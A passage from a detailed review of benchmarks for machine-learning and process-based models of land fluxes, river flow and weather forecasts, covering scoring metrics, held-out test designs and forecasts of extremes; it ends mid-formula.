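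This pattern is surprising because regressions usually do badly where they have little training data. Many edge conditions occurred at only one tower, so the empirical models had never trained on them when they predicted that tower. They must have learned the relevant behaviour from other weather. Cranko Page and colleagues therefore think missing processes are unlikely to explain why the land-surface models do worse. They suspect that developers have not tested their models' settings enough in such conditions, and that the models divide energy wrongly there, as Haughton and colleagues found in 2016.

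Cranko Page and colleagues also calculated how much these conditions matter to the overall scores. They combined all eight variables into small cells of similar weather, removed every cell with a loss ratio of at least 95%, and recalculated each model's iNMV:

| Flux | Average share of half-hours removed | Average improvement in iNMV |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible heat | 17% | 48% |
| Latent heat | 14% | 77% |
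| Net ecosystem exchange | 16% | 36% |

For sensible heat, MATSIRO had done worse than 1lin but now beat 3km27. For latent heat, several models that had beaten only 1lin now beat the LSTM. Removing all cells with a loss ratio of at least 50% put nine of the 11 models ahead of the LSTM on sensible heat as well, but it also removed an average of 52% of the half-hours.

These improvements are probably too large, for two reasons. The 16 million half-hours are spread over almost six million occupied cells, fewer than three per cell on average. A cell with one half-hour has a loss ratio of 0% or 100%, so the filter removes it whenever the model lost. Even a model as good as its rivals in all weather would lose some of these cells by chance, and its score would improve when they were removed. The comparison with the benchmarks is also uneven, because Cranko Page and colleagues removed the bad half-hours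 from the land-surface models' scores but kept the benchmarks' scores on the full data. The maps of paired variables are better evidence, since each has at most 2,500 cells. They support the claim that the models are weak in edge conditions, but they don't show how much the overall scores would improve if developers fixed this.

Filters based on physical grounds had much less effect. About 6% of the half-hours had impossible combinations of temperature and humidity, but removing them improved the iNMV by only 1% on average, so faulty weather records of this kind don't explain the result. Removing night-time or calm periods mostly left scores unchanged or made them worse, but Noah-MP's carbon score improved by 73% when night-time was removed. Plants don't photosynthesise in the dark, so this suggests a problem with how the model simulates respiration, especially from soil.

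### Why anyone still needs a land-surface model

A climate modeller might consider replacing a land-surface model with a regression that predicts fluxes better. The usual objection is that a regression trained on today's climate may fail in a warmer one with more carbon dioxide. Haughton, Abramowitz and Pitman don't find this objection decisive for moderate warming, because the towers already cover a much wider range of environments than any one place is likely to pass through in the next century. Their argument is weaker for carbon dioxide, which varies far less from tower to tower than it could over a century.

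Their stronger reason for keeping land-surface models is that climate models and impact studies also need runoff, soil moisture and soil temperature, which a flux regression doesn't provide. A land-surface model's parameters also have a physical meaning, so researchers can change one and study the effect, if data constrain it well enough. Haughton, Abramowitz and Pitman suggest that hybrids, with learned components that obey conservation laws, might combine the advantages of both.

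Abramowitz and colleagues question how much model complexity is justified for predicting fluxes. If a model runs ten processes in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the whole chain is right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They call this a crude analogy, but it explains why adding a realistic process can make predictions worse.

### Scoring land models over the whole globe

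Each flux tower measures an area of at most about a square kilometre, but people mostly use land models for regions or the globe. The International Land Model Benchmarking system (ILAMB) scores global land models against many observational products. It can reveal errors in places without towers and in quantities that towers don't measure.

The causes of those errors are harder to find. In a global run, the weather data come from a reanalysis whose errors are poorly known, and the global flux estimates used for comparison are often monthly and also lack error estimates. A mismatch may therefore come from the model, the weather data or the flux estimates. Monthly averages can also hide faults. Cranko Page and colleagues point out that a model's daily cycle could be twelve hours out of phase and a monthly comparison might not show it.

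Abramowitz and colleagues want both global and site tests to include empirical benchmarks. Without them, a model can score well on the seasonal cycle of evaporation even if a regression on sunlight would score just as well.

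## How well do learned models predict carbon, water and river flow at unmeasured sites?

Learned models predict photosynthesis and evaporation moderately well at flux towers left out of training, but not the net carbon balance, which they predict poorly. They are hardly better than a constant at predicting whether a year will be above or below a site's average. They are more successful with river flow, where networks trained on many rivers can beat conventional models even in catchments left out of training. However, many recent high scores come from rivers whose earlier flow was in the training data.

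### From a few hundred towers to a global map

Flux towers observe less than 0.015% of the world's land, according to *CarbonFluxBench* (Rozanov, Renganathan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers estimate fluxes everywhere else by upscaling. They train a model to predict the fluxes measured at the towers, using only inputs that are available worldwide, such as weather and satellite measurements of vegetation, and then run it on every cell of a global grid. Most towers stand in North America and Europe, so the model has to extrapolate in much of the tropics.

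The best-known upscaling project is FLUXCOM. Jung, Koirala and colleagues (2018, *The FLUXCOM ensemble of global land-atmosphere energy fluxes*) trained up to nine machine-learning methods on data from 224 towers and produced 147 global datasets of latent heat, sensible heat and net radiation. They varied the method, the weather data and the correction for energy missing from the tower measurements, to see from the spread between datasets how much these choices matter. They left out deserts because they had too few towers there.

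Its successor, *X-BASE* (Nelson, Walther and colleagues, 2024), estimates hourly fluxes on a 0.05° grid, about 5.5 km at the equator. It uses data from 294 towers and XGBoost, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It predicts net ecosystem exchange, gross primary productivity (the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis) and evapotranspiration (the water that evaporates from soil and wet surfaces or passes through plants). It also estimates the plants' share of evapotranspiration.

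Nelson and colleagues tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation, holding out whole towers and keeping towers less than 0.05° apart in the same fold. They scored the predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R². Most fluxes scored above 0.6 on most timescales. The models reproduced the daily and seasonal cycles best, but scored only 0.25 to 0.5 on departures from the usual seasonal cycle. They failed to reproduce year-to-year variation in any flux, or differences in net carbon exchange between sites.

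A model that scores well at towers can still produce a poor map. All the original FLUXCOM estimates showed much more net carbon uptake in the tropics than independent data suggested. X-BASE comes closer to atmospheric inversions, which infer carbon exchange from measured carbon dioxide in the air. For 2015–2020 it gives a global net uptake of 5.63 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with 4.12 and 3.46 billion in two inversions after correction for fires. Its estimate is 37% above the first and 63% above the second, though Nelson and colleagues call this good agreement. In many dry regions its estimates of evapotranspiration exceed rainfall, so the estimates are probably too high there.

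Models with nearly equal scores at towers can also produce different maps. In *On the added value of sequential deep learning*, Kraft, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared XGBoost and an ordinary neural network with two networks that use past weather, one of them an LSTM. With weather and satellite inputs, XGBoost and the ordinary network reached an NSE of 0.74 for hourly evapotranspiration at unseen towers, and the networks that use past weather reached 0.75 to 0.76. But the global maps from all four models had substantial biases where towers are scarce, and the neural networks gave lower global totals than other evidence supports. Adding vegetation type improved the predicted differences between towers but had a disproportionate effect on the maps, especially with XGBoost.

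The original FLUXCOM project found that the choice of inputs changed the maps more than the choice of method did. A benchmark for upscaling should therefore compare methods and also test models under conditions unlike those in their training data.

### Three tests in FLUXtrapolation

Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, turned the FLUXCOM approach into a benchmark with fixed data and splits. They used hourly data for 2015–2022 from 207 towers. The 13 inputs describe the weather, the sun's position, the vegetation type and the state of the surface as satellites measure it. Models predict evapotranspiration, photosynthesis and net carbon exchange in three tests:

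- **Later years:** train on 2015–2018 and test on 2019–2022 at the same towers, using only those with at least five years of data.
- **Unseen sites:** hold out 40 randomly chosen towers and train on the other 167.
- **Warmest sites:** hold out the 40 towers with the highest average temperature and train on the rest.

Because the draw is random, neighbouring towers can end up on opposite sides of the split. For example, this could happen to I18 North and I18 South, two towers at Rosemount in the United States. Some of the "unseen" sites may therefore be easier to predict than a remote place would be.

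A model can fail at a new site because conditions there differ from those in its training data, or because the same conditions produce a different flux. The second can happen when, for example, sites differ in soil type or in the plants growing under the trees, which affect fluxes but are not among the model's inputs. Fries and colleagues measure these two kinds of distribution shift separately.

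The shift in inputs is measured by training a classifier to tell whether an hour of data comes from the training or the test set. If the inputs were alike, the classifier would be right half the time. Its accuracy is lowest for test sets of later years, higher for unseen sites and highest for the warmest sites.

To measure the shift in the relation between inputs and flux, they fit a model to part of the training data. They then compare its error on other training hours with its error on the test hours. Before doing so, they weight the test hours to match the mix of conditions in the training data:

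weight = (1 − s) / s

Here s is the classifier's estimated probability that an hour with those inputs belongs to the test set. An hour that looks typical of the test set, with s = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25. An hour that looks typical of the training set, with s = 0.2, gets a weight of 4. If the error is still higher after this weighting, the relation between inputs and flux has probably changed. The table shows the increase in RMSE:

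| Flux | Later years | Unseen sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 14.1% | 7.5% | 21.1% |
| Photosynthesis | 13.5% | 16.6% | 2.4% |
| Net carbon exchange | 9.1% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

The warmest sites differ most in their inputs, but they show the largest change in the relation only for evapotranspiration. These percentages are rough. When Fries and colleagues weighted both sets towards the conditions they share, the increase for photosynthesis at the warmest sites was 8.0% instead of 2.4%. The method also drops test hours with s of 0.9 or more, so it can't measure a change in the least familiar conditions. Noisier measurements at the test towers could also raise the error, even if the plants there responded the same way.

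### Near-ties at typical sites, larger gaps at difficult ones

Fries and colleagues calculated the RMSE for each test site (or each site and year, in the later-years test) and reported the median and the 90th percentile. Only one site in ten has an error above the 90th percentile. The table gives errors for evapotranspiration in hundredths of a millimetre per hour:

| Model | Later years, median | Unseen sites, median | Warmest sites, median | Warmest sites, 90th percentile | Warmest sites, 90th percentile of weekly error |
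|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| CORAL | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Linear regression | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| MMD | 9.3 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Constant | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 | 16 | 6.6 |

The lowest median error rises from 3.9 for later years to 4.7 at randomly chosen unseen sites and 5.6 at the warmest sites. Part of the last increase is because evapotranspiration varies more at warm sites, where a constant prediction also has a higher error. The best model's skill relative to that constant prediction is 0.58, 0.51 and about 0.49 respectively, so by this measure the warmest sites are only slightly harder to predict than randomly chosen ones.

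The first four models are nearly tied at the median in the first two tests. They differ more at the difficult warm sites, especially in weekly averages. Group DRO's median weekly error there is 3.0, close to the neural network's 2.7, but its 90th percentile is 7.3, which is worse than always predicting a constant. A leaderboard of median hourly errors would not show this failure. Still, with 40 test sites the 90th percentile depends on the four or five worst ones, so the small differences between XGBoost, CORAL and the ordinary network don't establish a ranking.

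CORAL, MMD and Group DRO are methods for handling distribution shift. CORAL and MMD train a neural network to represent data from different towers in similar ways, while Group DRO gives extra weight to the training towers with the largest errors. None of them reliably beats the ordinary network. MMD has the best median score for photosynthesis by a small margin, averaged over all tests and timescales, but it does no better than a constant for evapotranspiration in later years. Such a large difference may reflect poor tuning, since Fries and colleagues tried only five settings for each of the three methods.

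All the models are weak at predicting variation from year to year. Here the constant predicts that every year will equal the site's average. At unseen sites, its 90th-percentile error for annual evapotranspiration is 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best models. For photosynthesis the constant does best, with 0.75 against 0.79. These figures are uncertain because no site has more than eight years of data, but the X-BASE cross-validation and the crop-yield models in CY-Bench show the same weakness in predicting year-to-year variation. A map made this way can show where plants usually take up more carbon, but it is poor evidence of how much a particular drought reduced the uptake.

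### CarbonBench and its different choices

Rozanov and colleagues released their benchmark in March 2026 as CarbonBench and later renamed it CarbonFluxBench. It has more than twice as many towers as FLUXtrapolation, but predicts daily instead of hourly fluxes:

| | FLUXtrapolation | CarbonFluxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Towers | 207 | 474 |
| Period | 2015–2022 | 2000–2024 |
| Fluxes | Evapotranspiration, photosynthesis, net carbon exchange | Photosynthesis, respiration, net carbon exchange |
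| Weather inputs | Mostly measured at the tower | ERA5-Land reanalysis |
| Test sets | Later years, random sites, warmest sites | Unseen sites, balanced by vegetation or by climate |
| Main score | RMSE | R² at each site |

The source of the weather data matters because a global map has to use reanalysis. Errors in the reanalysis lower a model's score in CarbonFluxBench, just as they would make a real map less accurate. FLUXtrapolation mostly excludes these errors.

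CarbonFluxBench tests extrapolation less severely than its description suggests. Every vegetation type and climate in its test sets also occurs in the training data, although Rozanov and colleagues say that it tests models on unseen ones. The climate split uses 15 of the 19 tropical towers for training and four for testing. Tropical sites have the largest average fluxes, but they make up only four of the 95 test sites, so they hardly affect the median score.

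Rozanov and colleagues compared nine models. Two of them, XGBoost and LightGBM, are boosted decision trees that use the inputs for a single day. The other seven use the previous 30 days and include an LSTM, a version of it that also receives the vegetation type and climate class (CT-LSTM), and TAM-RL, a network designed to separate what is specific to a place from what all places share. *Task Aware Modulation Using Representation Learning for Upsaling of Terrestrial Carbon Fluxes* (2026) extends TAM-RL to places without flux measurements.

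The table gives the median R² across test towers in the climate split. The number in brackets is the lower quartile, which a quarter of the towers fall below:

| Model | Photosynthesis | Respiration | Net carbon exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.47 (0.14) | 0.43 (−0.18) | 0.16 (−0.58) |
| LightGBM | 0.61 (0.29) | 0.54 (0.19) | 0.28 (0.05) |
| LSTM | 0.61 (0.23) | 0.40 (−0.15) | 0.24 (−0.06) |
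| CT-LSTM | 0.65 (0.24) | 0.49 (0.02) | 0.30 (−0.05) |
| TAM-RL | 0.64 (0.22) | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.27 (0.06) |

In the vegetation split, the best medians are lower, at 0.57 for photosynthesis, 0.45 for respiration and 0.22 for net carbon exchange.

Net exchange is hard to predict because it is a small difference between two large fluxes. If plants take up 10 grams of carbon per square metre in a day and the ecosystem releases 9, the net uptake is 1 gram. A model that overestimates photosynthesis by 10% but gets respiration right would predict a net uptake of 2 grams, an error of 100%.

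Rozanov and colleagues conclude that models with access to past days do better and that TAM-RL is the most robust, but the evidence for both claims is mixed. In the vegetation split, TAM-RL has the best lower quartile for photosynthesis, at 0.25 compared with 0.03 for LightGBM. In the climate split, LightGBM has the best lower quartile for both photosynthesis and respiration, even though it uses only one day of data. It also beats XGBoost by 0.11 on median respiration, twice the gap between LightGBM and TAM-RL. LightGBM and XGBoost are versions of the same basic method, so some of the ranking may come from tuning or implementation.

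The benchmark also includes MiCASA, a process-based carbon model from NASA. Its R² for photosynthesis and respiration is far below that of the learned models, but it predicts slightly different quantities, such as the carbon left after plants' own respiration. Only the scores for net exchange are directly comparable. In the climate split, MiCASA's median R² for net exchange is 0.13, within the learned models' range of 0.11 to 0.30, although its RMSE is higher than any of theirs. The advantage of machine learning is much smaller for net exchange, the flux that matters most to the carbon budget.

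### River flow as a contrasting case

A catchment is the land that drains to a given point on a river. Hydrologists want to predict the flow at that point from rainfall, temperature and fixed attributes such as slope and soil, including in "ungauged" catchments, where nobody measures the flow. The CAMELS datasets gave them a shared way to test these predictions. The first contains 671 catchments in the United States, and researchers have since built versions for other countries.

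In 2019 Frederik Kratzert and colleagues trained LSTMs on many CAMELS catchments together and tested them on catchments left out of training. The networks did better than conventional hydrological models calibrated on measured flow. The weather and catchment attributes evidently contained information that the conventional models were not using.

River flow may be easier to predict than net carbon exchange because it combines the runoff from a whole catchment, and over several years that runoff is roughly rainfall minus evaporation. A forest's carbon balance has no comparable constraint and also depends on the forest's history of fire and felling.

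A process-based model has since caught up with individual networks. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, began with a simple model that conserves water and lets it flow only from higher to lower potential. With the help of AI agents, Xia repeatedly looked for errors, added a process that might explain them, and kept the change if predictions improved. The final model, CaRT⁺, has 35 parameters per catchment. Xia trained it and the networks on flow from 1989–2008, and tested them on 2011–2019. The table gives the median NSE for single models:

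| Country | Catchments | CaRT⁺ | LSTM | LSTM with separate catchment inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 602 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| United States | 593 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| Australia | 505 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

In Britain and the United States, averages of three LSTMs are still ahead of averaged CaRT⁺ models by 0.003 to 0.012. The Australian result is useful evidence that the model's structure works elsewhere, because Xia did not use Australian data to develop it. But all the catchments in the table are gauged, and their earlier flow is in the training data, so the scores measure prediction for later years rather than for unmeasured rivers.

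Unlike the land models in PLUMBER2, which ran with default settings, CaRT⁺ learned its parameters from the same data as the networks. The result suggests that fitting both learned and process-based models to many sites can close some of the gap between them, but it doesn't show that the same would happen for land-surface fluxes.

### Other continents and extreme floods

Kratzert and colleagues later created Caravan, which puts river data from several continents into one format. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) used 5,203 of its catchments, with 14 daily weather and land variables and 51 fixed attributes for each. Caravan comes with open software for adding gauges, which *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) used in southern Africa.

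Caravan's common format can make predictions less accurate. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) tested an LSTM and a transformer on Caravan data from the United States, Brazil, Britain, Australia and Chile. Nearly all scores were lower than on the original CAMELS data, even though Caravan supplies more input variables. The likely cause is Caravan's weather data, which come from a global reanalysis and may describe local rainfall less accurately than national datasets do. The two networks differed little in every country, and the paper cautions against ranking them when the inputs are doubtful. As with FLUXCOM, improving the inputs may help more than changing the network.

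Using a large dataset doesn't guarantee that a study tests prediction on unmeasured rivers. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation* trains its model on data from 2001–2014 and tests it on data from 2018–2020 in the same catchments. The paper presents this as a test of unseen future climates, but the model can still use what it learned about each catchment.

Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, also split their data by years, and they predicted flows simulated by the US National Water Model rather than measured flows. Given only weather and catchment attributes, their LSTM and transformer both had a median normalised NSE of 0.56. On this scale, usually calculated as 1/(2 − NSE), predicting the average flow scores 0.5, so 0.56 corresponds to an ordinary NSE of only about 0.21. When the models also received the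 flow just downstream, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.90. Using downstream flow helps where there is a gauge nearby, but many ungauged rivers have none.

Tests that hold out whole catchments give stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues cite a test on 455 Australian catchments in which adding descriptions derived from a satellite foundation model improved predictions for the held-out catchments.

Akinrele and colleagues cite 2024 work by Grey Nearing and colleagues, who found that LSTMs can forecast extreme floods effectively in ungauged catchments. The usual median NSE is a poor test of this ability. If daily flow over nine years has a standard deviation of 5 m³/s, and a model predicts 40 m³/s on the day of a 100 m³/s flood, the squared error for that day is 3,600. The squared deviations from the mean over all 3,287 days add up to about 82,000, so this miss lowers the NSE by only 0.04. A model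 could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard even if it predicted less than half of an extreme flood's peak.

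## What has WeatherBench shown, and what can it not show?

On WeatherBench, machine-learning weather models went from far behind the best physics-based forecast in 2020 to ahead of it on average error by 2023. The benchmark's main scores can't show whether a forecast looks like real weather, agrees with weather stations or gives good warning of extremes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 fill some of these gaps. The best AI ensembles still outperform physics-based forecasts on record heat, including at weather stations. The most successful models for forecasting three to four weeks ahead still depend on physics-based forecasts.

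### From a five-layer network to GraphCast

For the original WeatherBench, Rasp and colleagues prepared hourly ERA5 data for 1979–2018 on three coarse grids. They scored forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) on the coarsest grid, which has only 2,048 cells. Their five-layer convolutional network, which made each forecast in a single step, had four times the ECMWF model's error in geopotential at three days. At five days, its geopotential RMSE was 757 m²/s². When they instead trained the network to predict six hours ahead and fed its output back in 20 times, the five-day RMSE rose to 1,559, which is worse than the 1,075 from always predicting the long-term average.

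The ECMWF model's finer resolution probably explained part of the gap. When run on a grid of about 310 km, the ECMWF model had an error of 743 at five days, only slightly lower than the network's.

Networks that other groups built for this benchmark in 2020 and 2021 also fell far short of physical models, as Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues recount in *WeatherBench 2* (2023). In 2022, Ryan Keisler matched some operational models with a graph neural network, which passes information between points on a mesh. He trained it to keep its error low over as many as 12 successive six-hour steps. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, then used a finer grid of about a million cells and had lower errors on many variables than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. GraphCast takes about a minute to produce a forecast on a single chip, while HRES takes most of an hour on a supercomputer.

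WeatherBench 2 compares such models on forecasts that start twice a day throughout 2020. It averages all forecasts to a 1.5° grid so that it can compare coarse models fairly with finer ones. The headline variables are geopotential, temperature, humidity and wind at upper levels, and temperature, wind, pressure and 24-hour rainfall at the surface. The baselines include climatology, HRES, and ECMWF's ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. A scorecard shows each model's RMSE and colours it by the percentage difference from HRES.

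The average of ECMWF's 50 ensemble forecasts was harder to beat than HRES. The leading learned models had lower errors than this average only for the first three to six days.

The WeatherBench website has since added newer models, including GenCast, Aurora, FGN and WeatherMesh 4. Google Research's *FAQ* for the site does not name a best model, because different users need different things from a forecast. It also notes that WeatherMesh 4 was trained on data from 2021–2023 as well as from the years before 2020. That model's score is therefore not quite comparable with the others.

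### Why a blurred forecast gets a lower error

When forecasts are scored by squared error, a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place scores worse than no storm at all, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on one of five neighbouring cells and leaves the other four dry. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell is off by 10 mm in two places, where the rain fell and where it was predicted, so its squared errors add up to 200. A forecast of no rain is off by 10 mm only where the rain fell, so its total is 100.

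A forecast that spreads the rain evenly, with 2 mm in each cell, does better still. It has one error of 8 mm and four of 2 mm, so the squared errors add up to 80. No single forecast has a lower average squared error, because 2 mm is the mean of the possible outcomes in each cell. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts, and blurs them more when the outcome is less certain.

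In WeatherBench 2, the learned models' forecasts lost much of their fine detail between six hours and three days ahead for most of the variables that Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues examined. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted the track of Hurricane Laura in 2020 reasonably well but underestimated its strength. The ensemble mean does well on RMSE, even though averaging 50 possible storms does not produce a realistic state of the atmosphere.

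The ranking of rainfall forecasts reverses when the metric changes from SEEPS to RMSE. SEEPS, a score used in WeatherBench 2, sorts conditions into dry, light rain and heavy rain, and discourages hedging between them. HRES ranks first on SEEPS, ahead of blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean, but falls behind them on RMSE.

### How the CRPS scores an ensemble

A forecaster who doesn't know where the storm will fall can issue an ensemble, with the storm in a different cell in each member. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well such a set of forecasts matches what happened. For M members f and an outcome o, WeatherBench 2 calculates

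CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |fₘ − o| − 1/[2M(M − 1)] Σₘ Σₙ |fₘ − fₙ|

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second, subtracted to give credit for spread, is half the average distance between two members. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

Take five members, each with 10 mm in a different cell. In the cell where the storm occurs, one member is right and four are wrong by 10 mm, so the first term is 8. Four of the ten possible pairs of members differ by 10 mm, which gives an average distance of 4 and a second term of 2. The CRPS is 8 − 2 = 6. In each dry cell it is 2 − 2 = 0. The table compares this ensemble with the single forecasts, adding up the scores over the five cells and averaging over the five possible outcomes:

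| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one cell, chosen by guessing | 160 | 16 |
| No rain | 100 | 10 |
| 2 mm in every cell | 80 | 16 |
| Ensemble with the storm in five different places | 80 (for its mean) | 6 |

The ensemble and the blurred forecast have the same mean, so squared error can't distinguish them, but the CRPS strongly favours the ensemble. If every member predicted 2 mm everywhere, they would all be wrong in every cell, with no spread between them to lower the score. The CRPS is lowest on average when the members come from the same distribution as the weather, so blurring them doesn't improve the average score.

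The CRPS has a limitation too, because it scores each cell separately. An ensemble in which one member has 10 mm in all five cells and the other four members are dry would also score 6. For someone managing a reservoir, a one-in-five chance of 50 mm in total is quite different from a certain total of 10 mm.

In 2023 the only learned ensemble in WeatherBench 2, from the part-physical model NeuralGCM, had about the same CRPS as ECMWF's ensemble at upper levels. Newer learned ensembles have a much lower (better) CRPS than ECMWF's, at least for temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of temperature 2 metres above land in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS of WeatherNext 2 (the operational name of FGN) was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% lower.

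A routine statistical correction of the ECMWF ensemble's bias and spread lowered its CRPS by 14%. Many weather services already apply similar corrections. The correction reduces WeatherNext 2's advantage over the ensemble to about 13%.

### Which record of the weather counts as the truth?

Most learned models train on ERA5, and WeatherBench 2 scores them against ERA5 for a later year. They can therefore learn ERA5's systematic errors and score better by repeating them. HRES is not trained on ERA5, so WeatherBench 2 scores it against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is fairer to HRES, but the scores for HRES and the learned models then measure error against different estimates of the weather.

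Starting a forecast from ERA5 also gives a model information from observations that wouldn't be available in real time. For a forecast that starts at midnight, ERA5 uses observations made up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis uses observations made up to three hours later. GraphCast's developers compared different starting times and found that the extra hours changed its RMSE by up to 5%. But the extra observations don't explain the learned models' success, because Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues found very similar scores when Pangu-Weather and GraphCast started from the operational analysis instead.

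Rainfall is the weakest part of the reference data, because neither ERA5 nor the operational analysis uses rainfall measurements directly. Google Research now advises against using analyses to judge rainfall forecasts, and keeps the rainfall scores mainly to demonstrate the method.

Weather stations offer a more independent check, and *WeatherReal* (2024) built a benchmark from their observations. *MAUSAM* (2025) tested global AI models over the Indian subcontinent and found that their forecasts of surface temperature and wind had larger errors when measured against 458 stations than against ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. At 15 days, the errors against stations were about twice those against ERA5. Model error does not explain the whole gap, because a station may not represent its whole grid cell.

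One response is to train models on station readings as well. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to WeatherNext 2 in *WeatherNext 3*. The new model takes hourly satellite images as input and is trained on ERA5, operational analyses, satellite estimates of rain and station readings. It can predict temperature at any point, given details such as elevation. They report that its errors are substantially lower than those of competing global models, even at stations left out of training.

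Those held-out stations are a random 5% of two networks. The larger network had roughly 15,000 stations in 2024, mostly in Europe and North America, so the training data probably include close neighbours of many held-out stations. The test is much less informative about remote places. An early version of the model had strong biases in the Andes and Himalayas, where there are few stations. The developers greatly reduced these biases by adding artificial station readings taken from the analyses.

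### Record heat, cold and wind

As with extreme floods, record temperatures hardly affect an average score. An error of 4 °C in the 0.5% of cases that break a heat record would raise a model's RMSE only from 1.50 to 1.52 °C. Researchers therefore have to score extremes separately, and their choice of method can determine which model scores best.

A 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues concluded that physics-based models predict record-breaking weather better than AI models. Zhang then helped to investigate why other studies disagreed. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored HRES and three AI models on the same 708 forecast starts in 2022. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and month. The table shows their results for heat records over land, pooled over forecasts one to ten days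 ahead. The last column follows from the first two and weighs misses and false alarms equally:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.27 |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 1,521, of which 531 were correct. Aurora forecast 380, of which 268 were correct. The AI models give blurred forecasts that seldom reach record values, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and often forecasts records at the wrong place or time.

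Biegert and colleagues then scored the size of the errors in several ways:

- Zhang's original study counted only the cases in which a record occurred. HRES generally wins on this score, because its false alarms cost nothing. A model that always predicted extreme heat could also do well.
- A squared error weighted towards values above the record also counts false alarms, and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses of the same size. At longer lead times HRES comes last and Aurora generally first.
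- Correcting each model's systematic errors before scoring measures how much information its forecasts contain. The models then differ much less, though Pangu-Weather generally remains the weakest.

None of these scores is right for every user. A city that opens cooling centres may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss, and would then prefer HRES to an uncorrected Aurora forecast. A probability forecast would serve the city better than either, because the city could choose how likely a record high must be before it opens them.

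Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded the forecasts of all 50 ECMWF members, even those made 12 hours ahead.

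These figures use the operational analysis as the truth. In 2022, the analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When ERA5 is used instead, the two AI ensembles score worse than ECMWF's on the Brier score for records at 72 hours but still score better at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they tested an earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, on 2020. It clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble on ERA5 but came last against the analysis, because each model does best on the dataset whose biases it has learned.

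The effect may be smaller once researchers remove those biases. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's forecasts before scoring them and finds broadly consistent results with both datasets.

To settle the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again beat ECMWF's, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 lowered the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast lowered it by 7% and 16%. About half of the record temperatures at the stations were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

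This is good evidence that AI ensembles can predict record heat a few days ahead, but it covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since doubled the resolution of its ensemble. The result may not hold for hurricanes or extreme rain, which are rarer and vary much more over short distances. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) offers a common framework for testing forecasts of high-impact weather.

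### Forecasting weeks ahead in the AI Weather Quest

The WeatherBench 2 test year is public, so developers can choose a model by its test score. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest competition avoids this by having teams submit forecasts before the weather happens. Each forecast can be checked within weeks, unlike a climate projection.

Every week, teams forecast temperature, sea-level pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each cell of a global 1.5° grid, they give the probability that the weekly value will fall in each of five ranges (quintiles) that have been equally common in the past. The first year consisted of four 13-week periods, starting in autumn 2025. Each team can enter up to three models, and the leaderboard ranks the team by its best one. A team must forecast all three variables throughout a period to qualify for that period's overall ranking.

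The competition uses the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), a skill score with climatology as the reference. Its error measure is the ranked probability score (RPS), which resembles the CRPS but works with categories:

RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

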